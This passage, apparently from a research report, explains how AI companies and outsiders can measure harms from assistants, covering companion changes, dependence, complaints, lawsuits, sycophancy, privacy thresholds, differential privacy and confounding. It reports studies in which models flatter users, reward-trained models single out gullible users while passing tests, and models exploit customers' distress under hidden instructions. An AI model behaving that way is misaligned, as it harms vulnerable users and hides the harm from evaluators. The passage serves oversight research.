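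Permanent changes can cause more distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts around 19 occasions when a company shut down, restricted or altered a companion, including the removal of GPT-4o, which drew protests. It compared the two weeks after each change with the earlier trend, and used unrelated communities to account for wider shifts in mood. On average, the odds that software would classify a post as anxious rose by 10.1% after a change, and the odds for suicidal language rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The range of plausible values for the increase in suicidal language just includes zero.

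The rise in suicidal language was larger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship, such as access to a particular model. But the researchers mostly selected changes that had already provoked documented complaints, which made them more likely to find distress. The people who posted after a change may also differ from those who posted before it.

Retention figures would give a misleading picture of some of these users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of an isolated person under stress who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the person felt rejected, grieved and stopped using it altogether. The company's figures would have shown excellent retention while the attachment was growing, then the loss of a good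 customer.

### When an assistant replaces other support

In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues graded conversations by how much the person relied on the assistant. At the moderate level, the person has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level they cannot get through the day without it. The researchers found 3,850 conversations at these two levels, or about one in 390 of their sample.

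Almost all the descriptions of these conversations mentioned intensive use, and compulsive use was common. Signs of what the assistant has displaced are more useful indicators. Users dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, said that only the assistant understood them, and worried about message limits or losing a conversation. People in one group consulted it before almost every action, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Most users had partial human support, but in about a quarter of the conversations other support was absent, estranged or rejected.

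A single transcript cannot show whether someone became isolated because they relied on an assistant or relied on it because they were already isolated. Someone may have stopped calling their sister because the assistant was easier to talk to, or turned to the assistant because their sister had stopped answering. To distinguish the two, a company would have to track over months what the same person says about other people, which is far more intrusive than analyzing one transcript.

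### When heavy use is a benefit

Some people use an assistant heavily because it does a great deal for them. A blind man might have one read his post, food labels and web pages aloud all day. He would score high on every usage measure, and an outage would upset him, as losing a pair of glasses would upset someone else. A housebound woman with no visitors may talk to an assistant for hours without giving up any human company. If a company treated their heavy use as a symptom of unhealthy dependence and capped it, it would harm the people it meant to protect.

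Research gives this objection some support. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. It did find an indirect link through problematic use. A group the researchers called "Fulfilled Dependent Users" had among the highest levels of problematic use. Fang and colleagues point to research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the largest group came to want the AI more and like it more.

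To distinguish benefit from dependence, a company needs to measure users' lives outside the app repeatedly, ideally starting before use becomes heavy. It could ask volunteers how they sleep, how often they see other people, what they can manage to do, and whether they use the assistant more than they mean to. The blind man's heavy use looks like a benefit if he gets through more of his post each month and is content with the time he spends using the assistant, whereas heavy use looks like dependence in someone who sleeps less, sees fewer friends and keeps wishing they could stop.

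Even then, an illness could both keep a person at home and increase their use. The most direct check is to see what happens when use falls. A company could offer help with cutting down to a randomly chosen half of its willing heavy users, then compare their sleep, friendships and daily tasks with those of the other half. The comparison would need to run for several weeks, because Do and colleagues found that stress jumped when a companion changed, then eased. By the end, people who had been dependent should be doing as well as before or better, while those who had lost a useful tool would still be managing less.

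## Complaints and harm reports from outside the product

The measurements described so far depend on a company's records or on volunteers in a study. Outsiders can also learn of harm when a user complains to a regulator, warns others on a forum or sues. These reports often describe what happened after the conversation ended, which usage logs can't show, but they come only from people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

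### Who reports, and what they record

| Channel | Who reports | What they record | Rough delay after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection complaints | Users, relatives, advocacy groups | A written account, usually unverified | Weeks or months, and longer before the public sees it |
| App reviews | Users of the mobile app | A star rating, a date and a sentence or two | Hours or days |
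| Forums | Users who like to discuss the product | Posts, replies, sometimes screenshots | Hours or days |
| Support groups | People who were harmed, and their families | Personal histories, often private | Weeks or months |
| Incident databases | Volunteers and editors, mostly working from news stories | A summary, a date and links | Days or weeks after the press coverage |
| Journalism | Reporters, with help from users, families and employees | Interviews, sometimes whole transcripts | Weeks or months |
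| Lawsuits | Injured people, bereaved families, state governments | Allegations, then documents and sworn testimony | Months to file, often years to finish |

Official complaints are few. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, accepts complaints from anyone. In 2025 Gizmodo used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total. Some users said they could not cancel a subscription or had paid a fake ChatGPT site, and one said the chatbot's feeding advice had made a puppy sick. Others described mental health crises.

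ChatGPT had about 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to a filing in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users worldwide show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that rate held in the United States, it would be about 47,000 people. Many of them may have been ill already, but even if ChatGPT made only one in a hundred of them worse, that would be about 470 people that week, five times the number of complaints the FTC received in the whole year.

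Some complaints come from groups that tested a product rather than from people it harmed. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC about therapy chatbots after testing them. 404 Media reported that the group built a chatbot on Meta's platform and specified that it was not a licensed therapist, but the chatbot still claimed to have a licence and gave a fake licence number. This counts as one complaint, though the fault could affect thousands of people.

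One person's experience can also appear in several channels. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a mathematical discovery with dangerous consequences. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how he warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, who did not reply. He later looked for help on social media, where he met Etienne Brisson, whose uncle had been through something similar. The New York Times analysed 300 hours of his conversation with ChatGPT, and in November 2025 he sued OpenAI. Anyone who added up forum posts, news stories and lawsuits would count him three times, but would miss his first reports to the authorities because they were about the discovery, not the chatbot.

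Reporters can examine far more text than a complaint form holds. The Wall Street Journal searched 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. These examples prove that such conversations happen, but they can't be used to calculate how common they are, because people chose which conversations to post. Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they contain dramatic cases and almost no ordinary ones, such as an assistant praising a bad business plan.

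### Lawsuits as evidence

The largest group of cases is in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and seven more suits followed on 6 November. On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases, so one court in San Francisco manages the evidence and motions for all of them. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* lists four counties where the suits began. By 1 December 2026 the number had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

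Filing dates depend on lawyers as well as on injuries, so an increase from 12 to 33 suits in ten months does not mean that harm nearly tripled. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, were behind all seven of the November suits and said then that they were investigating dozens of other possible claims.

The first eight suits all concern GPT-4o and harm that allegedly arose in or after April 2025. That pattern would fit a model that became more dangerous that spring, but it may also reflect the lawyers' need to stress what the cases share, because they want a court to coordinate them. The flattering April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain all the harm alleged after it. Even simple facts in such filings need checking, since the lawyers' petition gives one dead man's age as both 32 and 26.

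OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is fair, but litigation can eventually produce better evidence than other channels because, during discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to need terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 company staff. Those records could show what OpenAI's own measurements revealed about sycophancy and when its managers knew.

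The public may never see the documents from lawsuits against AI companies, because courts can keep them confidential and companies can settle before trial. A judge may also decide a case on a point of law. For example, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, so the strict rules of product liability do not apply. A ruling on that question would not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

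Lawsuits are slow even when a family acts quickly. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family waited three months for information while investigators examined his devices, then found American lawyers, who sued in October. His father told reporters for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Few complaint forms would capture such a detail, but the conversations were six months old by the time the suit was public.

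State governments have also sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

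Ten states have sued, but the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so the number of suits is weak evidence that the states reached the same conclusion independently. Governments can, however, obtain evidence that the public can't. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms.

### How users detect sycophancy

Reports appear on forums much sooner than in courts, and in much greater numbers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members. In January 2026, the researchers searched it for 73 keywords, such as "flattery" and "sycophantic". They kept 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025, written by 54,014 users. They read a selection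 closely and sorted what people described into three stages: observing sycophancy, detecting it and responding to it.

Users noticed behavior ranging from irritating compliments to agreement that made health anxiety worse. Some recognized this behavior by stock phrases, such as "absolutely phenomenal question". Others tested the assistant on something they already knew. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them all. People also asked a rival assistant the same question, or reworded the question and saw the answer reverse.

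Many users responded to the behaviour by writing custom instructions that demanded criticism, or by learning to ask questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. Others skimmed past the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Several of these responses hide the problem from the company. A user who skims past the praise leaves no sign of annoyance in the logs, and one who switches to a competitor looks like any other lost customer.

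Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concerns. Another 7.97% were about custom instructions to reduce it, 1.4% about addiction and 0.26% about an inflated view of oneself. Those who welcomed the behaviour included people dealing with trauma or isolation, some of whom credited it with saving their lives.

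These percentages are imprecise because software produced them by matching words against lists. The search terms included "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which can match posts on any subject. The software could also count a sarcastic "great, it loves all my ideas" as positive. The study provides much better evidence of how people detect flattery than of how many people do.

Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public. A bigger gap for detecting manipulation is that complaints miss people who never realise an assistant is flattering them. One user in the study lost all motivation and gave up on a project after learning about ChatGPT's people-pleasing. Before that, the user was convinced the project would succeed and would have had nothing to complain about.

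### Comparing complaints without counting users

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but regulators cannot tell from the reports how many people took the drug without trouble. They therefore check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with other drugs. An agency or researcher could sort complaints about assistants by model and subject and make the same comparison.

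Here is an invented example:

| | Harmful flattery | Other subjects | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (40 ÷ 2,000) = 6% ÷ 2% = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio compares flattery complaints with the remaining complaints, instead of with the total:

(60 ÷ 940) ÷ (40 ÷ 1,960) ≈ 3.1.

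The odds ratio and the proportional ratio are close when the subject is a small part of all complaints. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.1 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new model would easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is to look further when the proportional ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance unlikely.

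That does not mean the new model harms three times as many people. If it has 50 million users and the other models have 10 million between them, it receives 1.2 flattery complaints per million users and the others receive 4. It would then have fewer complaints per user despite its higher ratio.

The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to flattery. If the company fixed a billing fault that had caused 500 of the 940 other complaints, flattery would make up 60 of the remaining 500, or 12%. The proportional ratio would double to 6.0 even though the assistant was no more flattering than before.

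Even with the number of users, an analyst would not have a rate of harm, because

complaints = users × share harmed × share of those harmed who complain.

Publicity can make users more likely to report harm. After a newspaper writes about a flattering chatbot, the chatbot's users may recognise their own experience and report it, including harm from months earlier. Complaints then jump even though the model has not changed. If the story named only one model, complaints about that model also jump relative to complaints about others.

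Most people who are harmed never complain. The ratio of two models' complaint rates could still be informative if the same small fraction of harmed users complained about each model, because that fraction would cancel out. With flattery, the fraction may differ between models, because a more convincing model may leave fewer users aware of the harm. Suppose a new model harms three times as large a share of its users as the old one, but those users are only a third as likely to realise it. All else being equal, the ratio would be 1, so the complaints would not prompt an investigation.

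A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 60 complaints, remove duplicates, compare their dates with the news coverage and test the model, while a low ratio is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Complaints can also increase when an assistant becomes less sycophantic. In April 2025, people correctly complained that GPT-4o was flattering users. On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Protests filled r/ChatGPT almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and by Sunday Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

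Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and human evaluations to AI developers, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 soon afterwards. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as venting or asking for life advice, without knowing which model had written which reply. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with sycophancy 9% of the time and GPT-5 2%, yet they preferred GPT-4o in 48% of their verdicts and GPT-5 in 43%. Treating the volume of complaints as a measure of harm would have made the less sycophantic model look worse.

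Attachment explains part of the protest. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Altman said people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies. People can grieve for a model whether or not it was good for them, so the strength of a protest isn't evidence either way.

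But some people complained of more practical problems, such as broken workflows, and suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models without notice. Altman raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and promised to show which model was answering, which suggests that OpenAI took these complaints seriously. In Surge AI's test, the evaluators had no shared history with GPT-4o, so its five-point lead is hard to attribute to attachment. They often found it warmer and more natural, and criticised GPT-5's formulaic offers of further help. But the test is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was better, because the margin of error on that lead, with 850 conversations, is more than six points, and the test left out coding and other technical work.

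The abrupt removal made matters worse. People had no warning and at first could not switch back, and Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. But surprise was probably not the main cause of the trouble, because some users still protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o with notice in February 2026.

By then, the remaining users were probably those who valued GPT-4o most, so their reaction is weak evidence about the much larger group in August. The August protests probably had all three causes, with the lack of warning leading people with separate grievances to protest at once. The February protests point more clearly to attachment or a lasting preference. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, so that share could still be several hundred thousand people, enough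 to fill a forum with complaints.

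## How rare, severe harms disappear from aggregated data

If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would occur 1,000 times a day. The company's figures could still omit every case. The sample may miss them, privacy rules may hide them, false alarms may outnumber them, and an average may obscure them because other users are treated well.

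### What it means to find no cases

When Anthropic ran its studies for outside researchers in 2026, it drew about 250,000 conversations for each group. Suppose a sample of that size contains no case of some harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n conversations without a single case is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a company finds no cases in a sample of n conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250,000 conversations, the limit is 12 per million, or 1,200 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations.

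A company can afford a larger sample. Lowering the limit to one per million takes 3 million conversations. At the 2024 price of a Clio run, that would cost about $1,500, though using a larger model to grade behaviour would cost more.

The rule also holds only if the analysis would detect any case in the sample. Clustering often misses a lone case because it puts the case into the nearest large group, whose description then leaves it out. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

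### Groups too small to report

Even when the sample contains several cases, a company might not report them. Privacy rules usually set a minimum group size for reporting, and companies choose very different minimums. Google dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations from a 2026 study of Gemini. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use reported only on groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, gives only figures that cover more than 200 users.

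If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the threshold is 25 cases, a sample of 2.5 million conversations would reach the threshold on average but fall short about half the time. A 95% chance of finding at least 25 cases requires about 3.4 million conversations. With the disempowerment study's 1.5 million, the chance would have been about 1%.

Those 25 cases also have to end up in the same group. If the tool groups conversations by topic, and the cases are spread evenly over ten topics such as health, money and relationships, the sample must be ten times as large for any one topic to reach the threshold.

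| Threshold | Sample needed if all cases form one group | Sample needed for a given topic if cases spread over ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 million | 34 million |
| 50 | 6.2 million | 62 million |
| 100 | 11.7 million | 117 million |
| More than 200 | 22.5 million | 225 million |

These figures apply only if each case comes from a different person and the tool recognises every case. If the threshold is a number of users, one person with 30 alarming conversations counts once.

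Thresholds exist because descriptions of small groups can expose people. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested this by planting "canaries", invented strings such as email addresses, in a set of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the published descriptions quoted examples from their clusters, canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete email addresses, phone numbers and anything resembling a canary. This stopped the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

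The 22 lost clusters had held only about 7% of the canaries, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. The defences therefore removed two-fifths of the topics but probably kept nearly all the conversations. Mehta measures quality by how similar the conversations in a cluster are, and this score hardly changed because it covers only the clusters that remain. It is unclear whether the threshold prevented any leaks, since Mehta applied both defences together and the pattern matching alone might have caught every canary. The leak rate does not apply to Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

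Readers can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the company suppressed that figure. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. A company could prevent the subtraction by hiding a second category, but readers would then lose a figure that was safe to publish.

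Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster, after outside privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The change will protect users better but hide more of the rare behaviour. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a behaviour must occur in about one in 7,400 to have a 95% chance of reaching a minimum of 25, and in about one in 2,100 to reach a minimum of 100. The disempowerment study found severe action distortion potential in about one conversation in 6,000, so it would probably reach 25 but not 100.

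### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Thresholds and instructions to omit names make leaks less likely but don't rule them out. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered private details of synthetic medical chats from a local copy of Clio, which shows that Clio's layered safeguards give no formal guarantee of privacy.

Differential privacy provides one. It limits how much any single conversation can affect what a company publishes. For any two collections that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible reports,

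Pr[report on the first is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[report on the second is in E] + δ.

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for that protection to fail. If δ is zero, adding someone's conversation can make any particular report at most about 4% more likely when ε is 0.04, and up to about 148 times as likely when ε is 5.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a Google system that applies this guarantee to chatbot conversations. Like Clio, it summarises each conversation and converts the summary into a list of numbers. It then works as follows:

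1. A version of k-means with added noise chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds random noise to the count, and drops the cluster if the result is below a cut-off.
3. A model reads a sample of the cluster's conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword totals and keeps the most frequent.
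4. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The noise added to a count takes the value x with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 1, it changes the count by three or less about 97% of the time, which hardly matters for a cluster of 150. At ε = 0.1, it changes the count by more than 25 about 8% of the time, enough to erase a group of 25 or double it.

Clio relies on models to follow an instruction to leave out names. In Urania, the model that writes the descriptions is not given the conversations or any free-text summary of them, so it has no names to repeat. Urania's limit on what one conversation can reveal also holds regardless of how the models behave or what an attacker already knows.

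This privacy protection removes detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats and compared the topics they found. With its weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics the Clio version found and produced about 3,700 clusters. With its strongest, it covered 8% and produced about 300. Even the strongest setting used a total privacy budget of about 5, which is a loose guarantee.

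The losses may be uneven. One step up from the weakest setting, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, so the researchers suspected that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. The drop in coverage was not apparent from the quality of the summaries. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations, it chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time.

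Better engineering may recover some of those topics, but the guarantee itself limits how well anyone can detect rare harms. When δ is zero, any test based on the published report that raises false alarms with probability α can detect k cases with probability at most

e^(kε) · α.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. If a reader used its figures to test whether the data contained 25 cases of some harm, and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of detecting those cases would be at most e^(25 × 0.04) × 5%, or about 14%. The formula rules out reliable detection until there are about 75 cases. This matters little for the common uses the study described, though Tucker-Ray and colleagues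 note that noise in their measures of wording made precise comparisons impossible.

Urania's guarantee also covers a single conversation, not everything one person has written. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, a privacy budget of 0.04 per conversation adds up to 2. Their presence could then make a given report about 7.4 times as likely, compared with about 4% more likely for a single conversation. The heaviest users, who may have confided the most, therefore get the weakest protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

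### When false alarms outnumber real cases

A company that knows which harm it is looking for can build a classifier for that harm and count what the classifier flags, without waiting for a cluster to form.

Suppose the harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The classifier catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of other conversations (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

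| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real. A company that reported the raw number of flags would overstate the harm elevenfold. It could correct for this with

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate),

but for rare harms the correction is fragile. If the company believed the false alarm rate was 0.10% when it was really 0.09%, the formula would give a rate below zero. To measure the false alarm rate that precisely, it would need correct labels for hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations.

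OpenAI used targeted detection for its October 2025 estimates. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, the last group is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in how such rare events are measured have large effects on the results. It says it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it gives no sensitivity or specificity for its classifiers. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's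 replies were desirable, not whether users were in danger.

OpenAI found possible psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. If that is the raw share of flagged messages, the classifier wrongly flags at most one message in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example above. Even at that rate, though, every flag could be false. The estimates are therefore good evidence that such messages are rare, but weaker evidence of how many people are in trouble.

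OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable because it keeps refining its definitions. If the reported share of users with signs of psychosis doubled next year, the cause could be a worse model, different users or a broader definition. A company can measure the effect of a broader definition by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a while.

Tests on difficult cases can't replace these estimates, but they can show improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies in a new mental health test rose from 27% with the August model to 93% with the October model. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low.

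### How an average conceals a targeted minority

Perfect detection would still not be enough if the company reported only an average. Suppose an old model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of conversations, whoever the user is. A new model does so in 0.2% of conversations with most people, but in 40% of conversations with the 2% of users who respond well to encouragement. If everyone talks to it equally often, its average is

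0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.0%.

The overall rate has not changed, and 98% of users are better off. For the others, the risk is 40 times higher.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues produced a model much like this in an experiment where only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice. Those users' background stories implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still singled them out when the stories never mentioned gullibility. The targeting showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank.

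Because so few users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests. In related experiments, adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the mix. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the behaviour was being reduced.

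That experiment came five months before the GPT-4o update, and developers have since reported the effects of training on feedback from real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to attract "love" reactions. The most aggressively trained one began to overuse farewells such as "bye, sending love!", because similar messages had attracted those reactions before. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in commercial use, concluded that models that predict users' reactions are unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. One reason is that people tend to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team kept these predictions as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

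Both studies support the warning that models learn to exploit feedback. But they don't establish whether training on real users produces the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because targeting of a small group may not show up in an average the way an excess of farewells does.

Current models can target vulnerable people when a business gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. This manipulation came from the business's instructions, not from training on approval, but the same method could measure either kind. The researchers wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue".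 Across nine open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight. Averaging over both kinds of customer would have obscured that difference.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about safety tests. Models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, but the gap appeared only when the results were separated by vulnerability. To do this with real users, a company would have to infer who is ill, lonely or in debt, which is sensitive information. Matched pairs of invented messages avoid that problem, but they can reveal targeting only if the testers have guessed which cue triggers it.

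### Keeping severe cases visible

The easiest improvement is to group conversations by type of harm instead of by topic. If the cases of a harm are spread evenly over ten topics, this cuts the sample needed to detect them to a tenth. Sharma and colleagues did this in the disempowerment study, which let them find, in a sample of 1.5 million, groups of only about 50 people who regretted a message or had adopted a conspiracy theory. But someone has to define the harm beforehand, so open-ended clustering is still useful for finding unexpected problems, provided they are common enough.

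*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes DP-SPIN, a system that uses differential privacy to publish noisy totals for concepts chosen in advance. Each text adds at most one unit, which the system can divide among several concepts. These concepts stay the same across datasets, unlike Urania's clusters, so a company could compare January with June. DP-SPIN can also cap each person's total contribution, which extends the privacy guarantee from one conversation to everything a user has written.

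Under that cap, a person with 40 delusional conversations may count no more than a person with two. DP-SPIN's published plan also includes only the concepts with the largest totals, so a company that wanted to track rare harms would have to publish the noisy total for every concept. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and product reviews, which are shorter and simpler than conversations with an assistant.

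Pooling data over time helps with both sampling and thresholds. At 250,000 conversations a week, a company would reach the 3.4 million in the earlier example after 14 weeks. Tucker-Ray and colleagues drew on 90 days of conversations. But a long window can make a brief spike in harm look small. If a harm became ten times as common for four days after a bad update, about as long as the flattering GPT-4o update was live, a 90-day average would rise by only 40%. The company should therefore pool data separately for each version of the model. It would also need to reassess privacy. Anthropic's assurance that combining its studies will not identify people depends on each study using a fresh sample from its own period.

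For the most severe harms, someone probably has to read conversations. Privacy thresholds restrict what a company publishes, but they needn't restrict what a small, authorised team can see. Anthropic already switches its thresholds off for safety investigations. In the classifier example, 100 million conversations a day would produce about 109,000 flags, far too many to read, but reviewers could read a random 1,000 and expect to find about 83 real cases. The company could then estimate that 8.3% of flags are real, give or take 1.7 percentage points, and publish a corrected rate without revealing any conversation.

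Reading flagged conversations doesn't reveal how many cases the classifier missed. In the example, there are ten cases in every million conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one. They could search more efficiently by reading the conversations of users who later complained, or those that a different classifier flagged.

Tamkin and colleagues describe Anthropic staff reviewing conversations flagged for breaking the company's usage rules, but a user whose delusion the assistant has confirmed usually hasn't broken any. To review such cases, a company would need the user's consent or a separate policy that lets staff read conversations when the assistant may have done harm.

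## Selection bias and confounding in usage data

Even if a company counted every case of a behaviour correctly, a rise in the count would not show that its model had made anyone worse off. The rise could come from confounding, if a third factor such as distress affects both what the assistant says and how the person fares, or from selection bias, if the people in the data differ from the people the company wants to know about.

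### How distress can look like harm from the model

Suppose a company finds that users who received a lot of validation in March were more often worse off in April. In this diagram, each arrow means "affects", and the question mark is what the company wants to know.

```
                distress
               ↙        ↘
validating replies  ─?→  worse off
               ↘        ↙
            still in the data
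```

Distress can both lead people to seek validation from an assistant and make them worse off later, so validation and harm can be correlated in usage data even if validation harms nobody. For example, a man whose marriage is ending may repeatedly ask the assistant to confirm that he did nothing wrong, but he would probably have struggled in the following weeks whatever it replied.

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 users are in distress, and validation has no effect on anyone:

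| Group | Users | Worse off a month later |
|---|---|---|
| In distress, much validation | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| In distress, little validation | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Not in distress, much validation | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Not in distress, little validation | 720 | 36 (5%) |

Overall, 20% of the people who received much validation are worse off (40 of 200), compared with 7.5% of the rest (60 of 800). The difference disappears when the company compares distressed users only with each other, but to do that it has to know who they are. If it identifies only half of them, the rates among the users it believes to be fine are still 15.7% and 6.3%.

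The company also has to measure distress before the assistant replies. If it measures distress afterwards, and the assistant caused some of it, comparing equally distressed users hides part of the harm. The disempowerment study graded vulnerability from whole transcripts, so its grades can't be used to distinguish how vulnerable people were at the start of a conversation from how vulnerable they were at the end.

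### Who leaves, who rates and who is never counted

The two lower arrows in the diagram show a separate problem. Validation and its consequences both affect whether a person keeps using the assistant or gives a rating, and the company can analyse only the people who do.

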